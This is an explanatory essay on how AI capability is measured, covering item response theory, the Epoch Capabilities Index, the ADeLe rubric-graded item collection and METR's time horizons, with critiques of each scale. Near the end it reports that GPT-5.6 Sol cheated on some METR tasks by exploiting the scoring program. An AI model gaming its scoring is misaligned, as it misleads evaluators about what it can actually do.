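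An item that nobody has solved has the same problem in reverse. If ten models with an ability of 3 all fail an item, the probability of that result is 4% for a difficulty of 4, 62% for a difficulty of 6 and 99% for a difficulty of 10. The data make low difficulties implausible, but they can't distinguish 10 from 100. The item also doesn't help to compare the models, because they all got the same result. It may even be faulty and impossible to solve. IRT can expose some faulty items, because stronger models do no better on them than weaker ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a study by Truong and colleagues that searched nine benchmarks for such patterns. On the benchmark where this worked best, experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious items. But the method only works if some models solve the item and others don't, so it can't detect a faulty item that every model fails.

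When models solve only a few hard items, the estimate of those items' difficulty is finite but unreliable. If a model solves 2% of a set of hard items, their difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's ability when the slope is 1, but only 1.9 when the slope is 2. The slope is hard to estimate until some model reaches the steep part of the curve. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspect in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

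### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

That paper introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score for general capability. The method uses the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of items:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The left side is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right.

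Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can still get comparable values if a third model shares a benchmark with each of them. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that an old benchmark's difficulty is set to 0. Model A scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88%, so its capability is 2. B also scores 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above B's capability. Model C has taken only the new benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. C is therefore four units above A, and we can predict that it would score 98% on the old benchmark. If the new benchmark's slope is also unknown, at least two models of different capability must take both benchmarks.

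Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI calculates it in these steps:

1. It collects scores from its own tests, from public leaderboards and from developers' reports. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance with different amounts of reasoning, the highest one counts.
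2. It corrects for guessing and for known errors in the answer key. The old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors in 40% of its problems, so Epoch AI treats a score of 60% there as a perfect one and a score of 30% as half marks.
3. It fits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The result is a range of plausible values for each model, and the published ECI is the average of that range.
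4. It fixes the zero and the unit of this raw scale by convention. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1.
5. It converts the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

The last two steps set the scale's zero and unit, which the data do not determine. Ho and colleagues instead set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. Their zero corresponds to an ECI of about 87, and a score of 0 on either scale does not mean that a model has no capability.

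Epoch AI calls single ECI values meaningless but says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. Lord's argument supports this objection. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, but another curve could fit the same scores and make the yearly gains uneven.

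The two reference models don't make the index independent of the other models either, so it is still population-referenced. Epoch AI refits everything whenever new data arrive, and a model's value may change even if nobody has tested it again. So far these changes have been modest, at least for models that many benchmarks cover. If we convert the 2025 paper's values for 15 other well-known models to the ECI scale, they differ from Epoch AI's values of September 2026 by 0.9 points on average and 2.3 at most, even though Epoch AI changed the fitting method and added more than 20 benchmarks in between.

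### Extending the index upwards

When a benchmark becomes too easy for the best models, Epoch AI keeps the existing scores and adds harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande among the older benchmarks still used in the calculation. They no longer separate the best models, but they connect today's scale to the models of 2023.

This works only if enough models get intermediate scores on both old and new benchmarks. Suppose a sudden advance produces models that score 100% on every old benchmark, while all earlier models score 0% on every new one. We could then raise the new models' estimated abilities and the new benchmarks' estimated difficulties by ten units, and the predicted scores would barely change, so we couldn't tell how far apart the two generations are.

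A profile titled *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same formula.

Errors also build up from one link to the next. In the example above, suppose model B had seen some of the old benchmark's answers in training and its true success rate there was 82% rather than 88%. Its true capability would then be 1.5 instead of 2, and the estimates for the new benchmark, model C and everything later connected through them would also be half a unit too high. If each link has an independent random error of 0.3 units, the typical total error is 0.6 after four links and 0.9 after nine. If the errors are all in the same direction, as they might be when developers routinely train on older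 benchmarks, the total after nine links is 2.7. Errors in the size of the unit multiply, so a scale that stretches by 10% at each link is 46% too long after four.

The ECI is less fragile than such a chain because many benchmarks overlap and Epoch AI fits them all at once. But its published uncertainty still grows with distance from the two reference models, which have none by definition. The 90% interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, and 6 points wide for Claude Opus 5, which scores 162. Lower on the scale, it is 9 points wide for GPT-4, which scores 126, and 18 for LLaMA-7B, which scores 96. We can't attribute all of this growth to accumulated error, because Epoch AI also has fewer results for small models. Epoch AI also calculates the intervals on the assumption that the formula is right, so they leave out shared biases such as training on old benchmarks.

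Epoch AI says that the ECI, like a chess rating, has no maximum. This is true of the formula, but in practice the benchmarks limit how high an ECI can be measured. The calculation can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9%. On the curve for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of about 178, whereas 99.99% would correspond to about 189. The ECI of a model with only perfect scores would therefore depend partly on this rounding. Epoch AI avoids the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. As a result, a model that scored above 90% on everything would get no ECI until someone built harder benchmarks.

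Those benchmarks can also reintroduce human standards. METR's time horizons, which are based on how long skilled people take to complete tasks, are among the 59 inputs. The ECI's unit doesn't depend on them, but some agreement between the two measures is now expected because one is an input to the other.

Using whole benchmarks instead of items also makes a question's weight depend on how benchmarks are divided. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two equally hard halves, the fit would give its questions about twice the weight, even though no model's answers had changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they used totals because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items.

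### One theory of capability among several

Jo and Wilson's complaint about unstated theories of capability also applies to IRT. Its common one-ability version assumes that a model has a single hidden ability, and that more of it raises the chance of success on every item. A *cognitive diagnostic model* instead treats capability as a list of skills that an examinee either has or lacks. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so being good at addition doesn't make up for being unable to subtract. A *Bayesian network* also lets skills depend on one another.

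To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models answered questions from eight tasks in the benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard and LMEntry, with several phrasings of each question. One analysis used plain accuracy, another used IRT, and the other two used skill lists and a Bayesian network.

Accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order but differed on how far apart they were. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a task about word categories and a task about recognising sarcasm, but IRT gave it a higher ability on the first because the questions were harder. The two skill-based theories differed more. The models did badly at recommending films, which the skill list could explain only by poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, attributed much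 of the failure to gaps in that knowledge, and rated the models' social reasoning markedly higher. An evaluator would therefore have drawn different conclusions from the same answers about what the models lacked.

People who use IRT can reply that its assumptions are at least explicit enough to test, and that a rough theory may still predict well. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but chose one for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fitted values explain an average of 81% of the variation between models. The agreement on rankings in Jo and Wilson's experiment also supports using IRT, since someone who only wants to know which model is better will usually get the same answer from either method.

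This defence is much weaker for a scale that is supposed to measure distances. Results from seven small models also can't show whether the rankings would still agree among much stronger ones. The ECI's prediction errors also have a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a developer improved only its models' programming, their gain on the index would depend on how many programming benchmarks Epoch AI had included.

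The single number fails more visibly when people take the same tests as AI models. Most humans get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single ability scale can't fit both patterns, because it ranks the tests' difficulty the same way for everyone. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore fits four abilities instead of one, and it predicted left-out scores far better.

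But its data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of examinee and benchmark, too few to determine the abilities on their own, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The results became mostly consistent only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

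## Grading difficulty with written rubrics

Researchers can also choose in advance which abilities to measure and write a rubric for each. For logical reasoning, for instance, they define the ability and describe questions that need a little or a lot of it. They then grade every item against the rubric. Unlike estimating difficulty with IRT, this doesn't require anyone to have tried the item.

In a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric, or grading guide, for each of 18 abilities and other sources of difficulty. They used a language model to grade 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks with these rubrics. The graded collection is called ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), and an item's grade on one rubric is its demand level.

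### From an item to its demand levels

Eleven of the rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and "mind modelling" (working out what other people believe or want). Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, and *volume* is based on how long a competent person needs to complete it. Each item also gets a nineteenth number, the chance that a guess fails.

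Each rubric has a general definition, followed by a description and three example tasks for every level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). In the rubric for spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball lands in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. In the knowledge rubrics, levels run roughly from elementary school at 1 to graduate education at 5. The plus sign means that the top level includes everything from 5 upwards.

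OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the items. It received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and then gave a whole number from 0 to 5. For example, it gave a question about a 58-year-old man a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine. The same question got a 4 for knowledge of natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning, a 2 (a low demand) for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for mind modelling. Because 5 was the highest grade GPT-4o could give, an item that deserved a 9 would also have got a 5.

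To check the grades, five of the paper's authors graded 900 items, 50 for each rubric, with three of them grading each item. If their grades for an item were two or more levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority grade. They measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the grades with the spread that random grading would produce. The index is 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. The human graders' agreement with one another before any discussion averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final grades averaged 0.86.

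Small differences between graders lower this index only slightly. On a six-level scale, random grades have a variance of about 2.9, while two grades one level apart have a variance of 0.5. Two graders who differed by exactly one level on every item would therefore get 1 − 0.5/2.9, or 0.83. The result shows that GPT-4o rarely made large errors, but it could have been one level off on most items.

### Reading off a model's abilities

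Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, solved 10% of the items, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, solved 84%. To get a characteristic curve for each rubric, they had to deal with the problem that nearly every item requires several abilities at once. They did so in three steps:

1. For each level of a rubric, they kept only the items that had no higher grade on any other rubric. The question about the 58-year-old man therefore counts only towards applied-science knowledge at level 5.
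2. They calculated the share of these items that the model solved at each level from 1 to 5 and fitted a logistic curve. They also added an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half of the total weight in the fit.
3. They took the area under the curve as the model's ability. For a model that solves almost everything at level 0, this area equals the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike that level, the area can't be negative.

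Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities. Larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning. These reasoning models also did better at mind modelling, though only about 300 items measured it.

Selecting items in the first step doesn't fully separate the abilities. Suppose a model knows enough medicine for the question about the 58-year-old man but too little natural science. Its failure lowers its applied-sciences score but not its natural-science score, because the item's natural-science grade is only 4, which is too low for that curve to include it.

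The rule also treats an item with a 5 for logical reasoning and low grades elsewhere as equal to one with a 5 on every rubric. A model that solves 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second scores 60% at level 5 if the two kinds are equally common, but 50% if three quarters of the items are of the second kind. Its measured ability therefore depends on the mix of items, even though every item's level is fixed.

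Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that their curves depend on how the demands are correlated in the collection. When they cut the collection to 6,179 items by removing many with similar demand levels, the ability profiles stayed nearly the same. This is some evidence that the mix matters little in practice, but the remaining items came from the same 20 benchmarks.

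### Predicting success on new items

If the demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which items a model will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, using only each item's 18 demand levels and the chance that a guess fails. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a random forest that receives the average of numerical codes for the question's words, and the other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task.

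The table shows how well each method separates successes from failures. A score of 0.75 means that if we pick one item the model solved and one it failed, the method gives the solved item the higher chance of success 75% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5. The averages over the 15 models give more weight to stronger models.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word codes | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
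| From the same tasks as the training items | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand levels did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

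Part of this success doesn't require 18 rubrics. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. That rating alone scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the rubrics added only about 0.05, and five of the demand levels plus the chance that a guess fails scored 0.74, almost as high as the full set. The other rubrics may still help explain why a model fails, which a general difficulty rating can't do.

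The predictions were also worse for the strongest model, o1. On new benchmarks, predictions from the demand levels scored 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute such results partly to a lack of items hard enough to make the best models fail.

### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

Zhou and colleagues also use the demand levels to check whether a benchmark tests what its makers say it does. A benchmark lacks *sensitivity* if its items don't cover a range of levels for the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks *specificity* if those items also demand other abilities.

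One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also tests almost everything else to a considerable degree, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model could therefore fail the questions for many reasons unrelated to logic. The reasoning part of LiveBench, which is meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, has a similar problem.

Zhou and colleagues criticise three benchmarks on reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) for covering too narrow a range of difficulty. This criticism is less certain because none of the 18 rubrics deals specifically with time, so they may only partly capture what makes a question about a complicated sequence of events hard.

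### Where people come back in

An item's level stays the same when a new AI model takes the test, so the levels don't depend on the tested population as IRT difficulties do. But Zhou and colleagues used a different population, humans, to set the spacing between levels. Their rule of thumb is that an item belongs to level *l* if at least 95% of groups of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people would include someone who solves it. They write that an item's level is the highest number for which this holds, but larger groups are more likely to include a solver, so the rule makes sense only with the lowest.

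For level 5, the rule requires that groups of 100,000 people nearly always include someone who can solve the item, but that groups of 10,000 do not nearly always include one. About 3 to 30 people in 100,000 can solve such an item. Zhou and colleagues based the rule on education statistics for the knowledge rubrics, then extended it to the other rubrics. They didn't measure how many people could solve each item. Romero and colleagues have since tried to estimate this for the world population.

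As with horsepower, the reference group only sets the unit, so nobody needs to test people again once the rubrics exist. But the rule can't define levels indefinitely. Level 10 would require groups of 10 billion people, more than are alive today, and an item that no living person can solve has no level under this rule. Extending the scale that far requires some other basis for rating an item 11 instead of 12.

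The rubrics also reflect human choices. Zhou and colleagues wrote them by adapting an earlier list of abilities that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, and revised them while trying them out on human and AI graders. They accept that every such list reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it. The five people who checked the grades were also co-authors, so the agreement figures don't show whether outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* presents the project as collaborative, which would let others propose further rubrics.

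An item's levels may also change with the annotator, the model that does the grading. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, average agreement with the human consensus fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B it fell to 0.74. On knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, agreement fell from 0.81 with GPT-4o to 0.67 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.54 with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage that a language model's grades are reproducible and will improve as models get better, but these two advantages conflict because a better annotator grades some items differently. The scale stays stable if the old annotator is kept, but replacing it means regrading the old items and recalculating every model's abilities.

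### An open scale with few items at the top

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the published paper's conclusion, which lists "saturation" among the problems the method addresses. The scale addresses saturation because its levels have no upper limit, but the current items don't. Zhou and colleagues say that the collection has very few high-quality items at level 5 or above and that the best models still solve many of them.

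Abilities above 5 are therefore extrapolations, and they can depend heavily on the artificial point at level 20. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items at every level from 1 to 5, perhaps because a tenth of the answer keys are wrong. Fitting the curve by least squares with the weights described above gives an ability of about 9, but moving the artificial point to level 10 lowers it to about 6.5. For a model that solves everything, a steep curve that drops anywhere between levels 5 and 20 fits almost perfectly. The artificial point matters much less for a model whose success rate falls steeply between levels 1 and 5.

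Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder items, for instance from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. They would keep the current rubrics and write a second set, with levels from 5 to 10+, for items graded 5+. They argue that even the best human and machine graders would find a single ten-level rubric too hard to apply. Using two stages would leave grades 0 to 4 unchanged, so models that mostly fail at level 5 would keep roughly the same ability scores. But the current grade of 5 includes everything above it, so scores near the top could change once the harder items move to higher levels.

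Finding valid items for those levels may be difficult because the current method can remove hard items by mistake. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the answer keys and dropped items whose official answers it considered surely wrong. A researcher reviewed 50 of these and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell on 62%. Some of the removed items may have had correct official answers that neither GPT-4o nor the reviewer could recognise.

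Zhou and colleagues removed about another 12% of items as hard to verify, because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. In a hand check of 100 of the remaining gradings, 98 were right. Both filters probably made the collection more reliable. At higher capability levels, however, they would tend to exclude items that are too hard for the checking models, so the scoring could reintroduce a ceiling that the scale doesn't have.

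### Grading items that the annotator can't solve

A harder collection also needs an annotator that can recognise demands beyond its own ability. This is possible because seeing that a question requires graduate-level chemistry can be much easier than answering it.

The experiment with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that a weak model's grades can carry a lot of information about what is hard for a much stronger one. A predictor trained on Llama's grades separated o1's successes from its failures with a score of 0.81 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o's grades. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Llama-3.1-8B on the items, but a slightly larger relative with 11 billion parameters solved only 46% of them, far fewer than o1. However, the predictor had learned from o1's results how the grades related to its success, which is easier than grading without any results from the stronger model. On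 new benchmarks, the score for o1 dropped to 0.68.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's grades differed more from the human consensus on items it couldn't solve. They found almost no relationship on average, with a correlation of −0.06. But each rubric had only 50 items, and the correlations for individual rubrics ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for knowledge of applied sciences, so the average could hide a problem on some rubrics. A more serious limitation is that the human consensus may also be wrong on the hardest items. Zhou and colleagues say some of these items were beyond the graders' expertise, and they don't regard the human grades as the truth.

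GPT-4o solved some items that both people and GPT-4o had given a 5. One is a multiple-choice question about how a student who sues her university should deliver the court papers. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and suggest that either both grades were wrong or the rubrics miss something about the item. GPT-4o may also have guessed correctly by luck.

The opposite error, grading a hard question as easy, matters more for a scale meant to extend beyond current systems. A schoolchild can understand the question "Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes?", but mathematicians have failed to answer it for centuries. An annotator that didn't recognise it would have little reason to give it a high difficulty grade. Nobody may know how hard a less famous problem is until someone solves it. Other questions look hard but have a shortcut. If a question supplies maps and angles for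 calculating the distance between two villages, a model that already knows the distance can skip all the reasoning.

### The distance between levels

Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to form a ratio scale, so that level 6 means twice the demand of level 3. They take this to mean that doubling the demand should halve the log odds (the logarithm of the odds of success).

The fitted logistic curve doesn't halve a model's log odds when the demand doubles. If a model has an ability of 4 and its odds of success fall by a factor of *e* per level, its log odds are 1 at level 3, a success rate of 73%, and −2 at level 6, a success rate of 12%. Halving the log odds would instead give 0.5 at level 6, a success rate of 62%. Under the halving rule, a model that succeeds more than half the time at one level could never fall below 50%, however often the demand doubled, because half of a positive number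 is still positive.

The levels can also be defined by the human rule of thumb, under which a tenth as many people can solve an item at each successive level. A level 6 item would then be solvable by a thousandth as many people as a level 3 item. This would make the steps uniform, but it wouldn't give the scale the true zero that Zhou and colleagues want. They define level 0 as no demand at all, while the human rule puts every item there that at least 95% of people can solve. That would include adding two and three, which still takes some arithmetic.

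The prediction results can't show whether the levels are equally spaced either. Random forests are made of decision trees, which only check whether a grade is above or below some cutoff, so their success is evidence only that the levels put items in a useful order.

In their defence, Zhou and colleagues cite the common convention of treating an ordered scale with at least five levels as an interval or ratio scale. They also say they spaced each rubric's levels to match the human rule. This could be tested by measuring how many people solve items at each level, which the original study did not do.

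### Tracking progress on the 18 scales

An independent re-analysis examined how the ability scores of 21 models changed with release date. It combined the 18 rubrics into ten groups and fitted a line to the best models in each. The scores rose almost linearly in every group except attention, and by 2025 the trend had passed level 5 in all of them, with no sign of a plateau.

The upward trend comes partly from how the re-analysis selected models. It included a model only if it scored at least as high as every earlier one, so the scores in the trend could never fall. The rate of increase is more informative, but it depends on whether the steps between levels are equal. The re-analysis also notes weaknesses in the data. No item has a grade above 5, so the best models' scores reflect how reliably they solve items that are mostly too easy for them. The tests used only text, allowed no external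 tools, and left out important model families such as Claude.

A linear trend is easiest to interpret on the Volume scale, because Volume levels follow the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete an item. Apart from the lowest levels, each step means about ten times as much working time, and level 5 starts at around 16 hours. A steady rise on this scale therefore means that the length of the tasks models can handle grows exponentially. Logical reasoning and mind modelling have no comparable quantity to show whether a rise from 3 to 4 is as large as one from 4 to 5.

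## Human working time and human success rates as the ruler

METR, like the Volume rubric, measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it, but METR uses that time as the whole scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this because ordinary benchmarks can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test that suits one of them is far too easy or far too hard for the other.

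### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

The method has three steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, with a bonus for succeeding and for being fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, using tools such as a command line. A program scores the attempts, and METR counts each as a success or a failure. If a task allows partial scores, the pass mark is roughly what the human professionals achieved.
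3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes against the logarithm of task length. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has this formula:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t is$ how long the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the model's curve. This closely resembles the two-parameter formula of IRT, with $\ln t$ as the difficulty and $\ln h$ as the ability. But the difficulty comes from timing humans instead of from the models' results, and the slope varies by model instead of by item.

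For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. The model succeeds 64% of the time on one-hour tasks, 36% on four-hour tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

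Human working time does not describe how long the model itself works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The original 170 tasks take people anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. On these tasks, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes.

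A model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested, and METR can time people on a task before any AI has solved it. The scale is in minutes, so it also has a true zero and, in principle, no ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares GPT-5's horizon of about three hours with GPT-2's two seconds and concludes that GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times "harder". His quotation marks are warranted, because a ratio of human working times isn't necessarily a ratio of difficulty or ability.

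### What an hour measures

METR's curve is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this with the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, letting the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost evenly with each doubling. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

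Reading time may be part of the reason. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One task may take twice as long as another just because its instructions are longer. Fithian's conversion corrects for such effects, but it uses AI models' results to do so, which makes the corrected spacing depend on which models took the test. Timing people was supposed to avoid that dependence.

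Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed another third. On the rest, its results varied between attempts. A 50% success rate at some length can thus mean that a model reliably does half the tasks and can't do the others.

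METR also needs a rule for what counts as one task, because anyone can bundle short tasks into a long one. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could easily split the work. A long task, as METR defines it, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

The choice of people matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real programming issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One issue took an employee 5 minutes and a contractor 81, a difference of four doublings on METR's scale. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that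 the whole scale depends on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the timed professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

These people also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the humans' time horizon in the same way as a model's and got about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people to work for up to eight. They consider this figure too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to another task. But the scale would be easier to interpret if a person given eight hours had a horizon of about eight hours.

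Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler estimates that including them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals normally differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37.

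### Where the tasks run out

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more. The additions made estimates more precise for the models of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon.

A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. The statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the calculation that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons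 by up to 20% but affected older models less.

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. IRT has the same problem with perfect scores, but there it produces an infinite ability estimate instead of a wide range of hours. METR's intervals at least show the uncertainty, which a percentage score near 100% does not.

A scale with automatic scoring can still depend on human judgement, especially when a model is good at finding flaws in the scoring. In June 2026, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. The model looks much weaker if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. METR searches for cheating both automatically and manually, and human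 reviewers make the final decision.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to time. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. If half of all attempts fail and failed attempts take just as long, three successful timings would cost about $48,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for this.

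METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the added tasks have much longer estimated human completion times and that some are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take a person about a work week. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that METR has moved the ceiling well above 16 hours.

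Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks cover work that the original collection left out because a program couldn't score it. But scoring them depends on human judges, whose own ability can become the ceiling.

### Tasks that nobody can finish

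Kwa and colleagues made sure that at least one person had completed each task in their collection. This showed that the tasks were possible, but a task that no human can complete can't be placed on the scale in the same way. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is still unproven, so the time mathematicians have spent on it so far gives only a lower bound on the task's length. The true length could be slightly more or a thousand times more, or no amount of human work might be enough.

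Someone could estimate the time instead, but then the item's position depends on a guess that nobody can check by timing a person. Even tasks that people can do eventually become too long for one person. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, about twelve doublings above 16 hours. For longer tasks, evaluators would have to time teams or generations of researchers, and the result would depend on how well these people divided the work.

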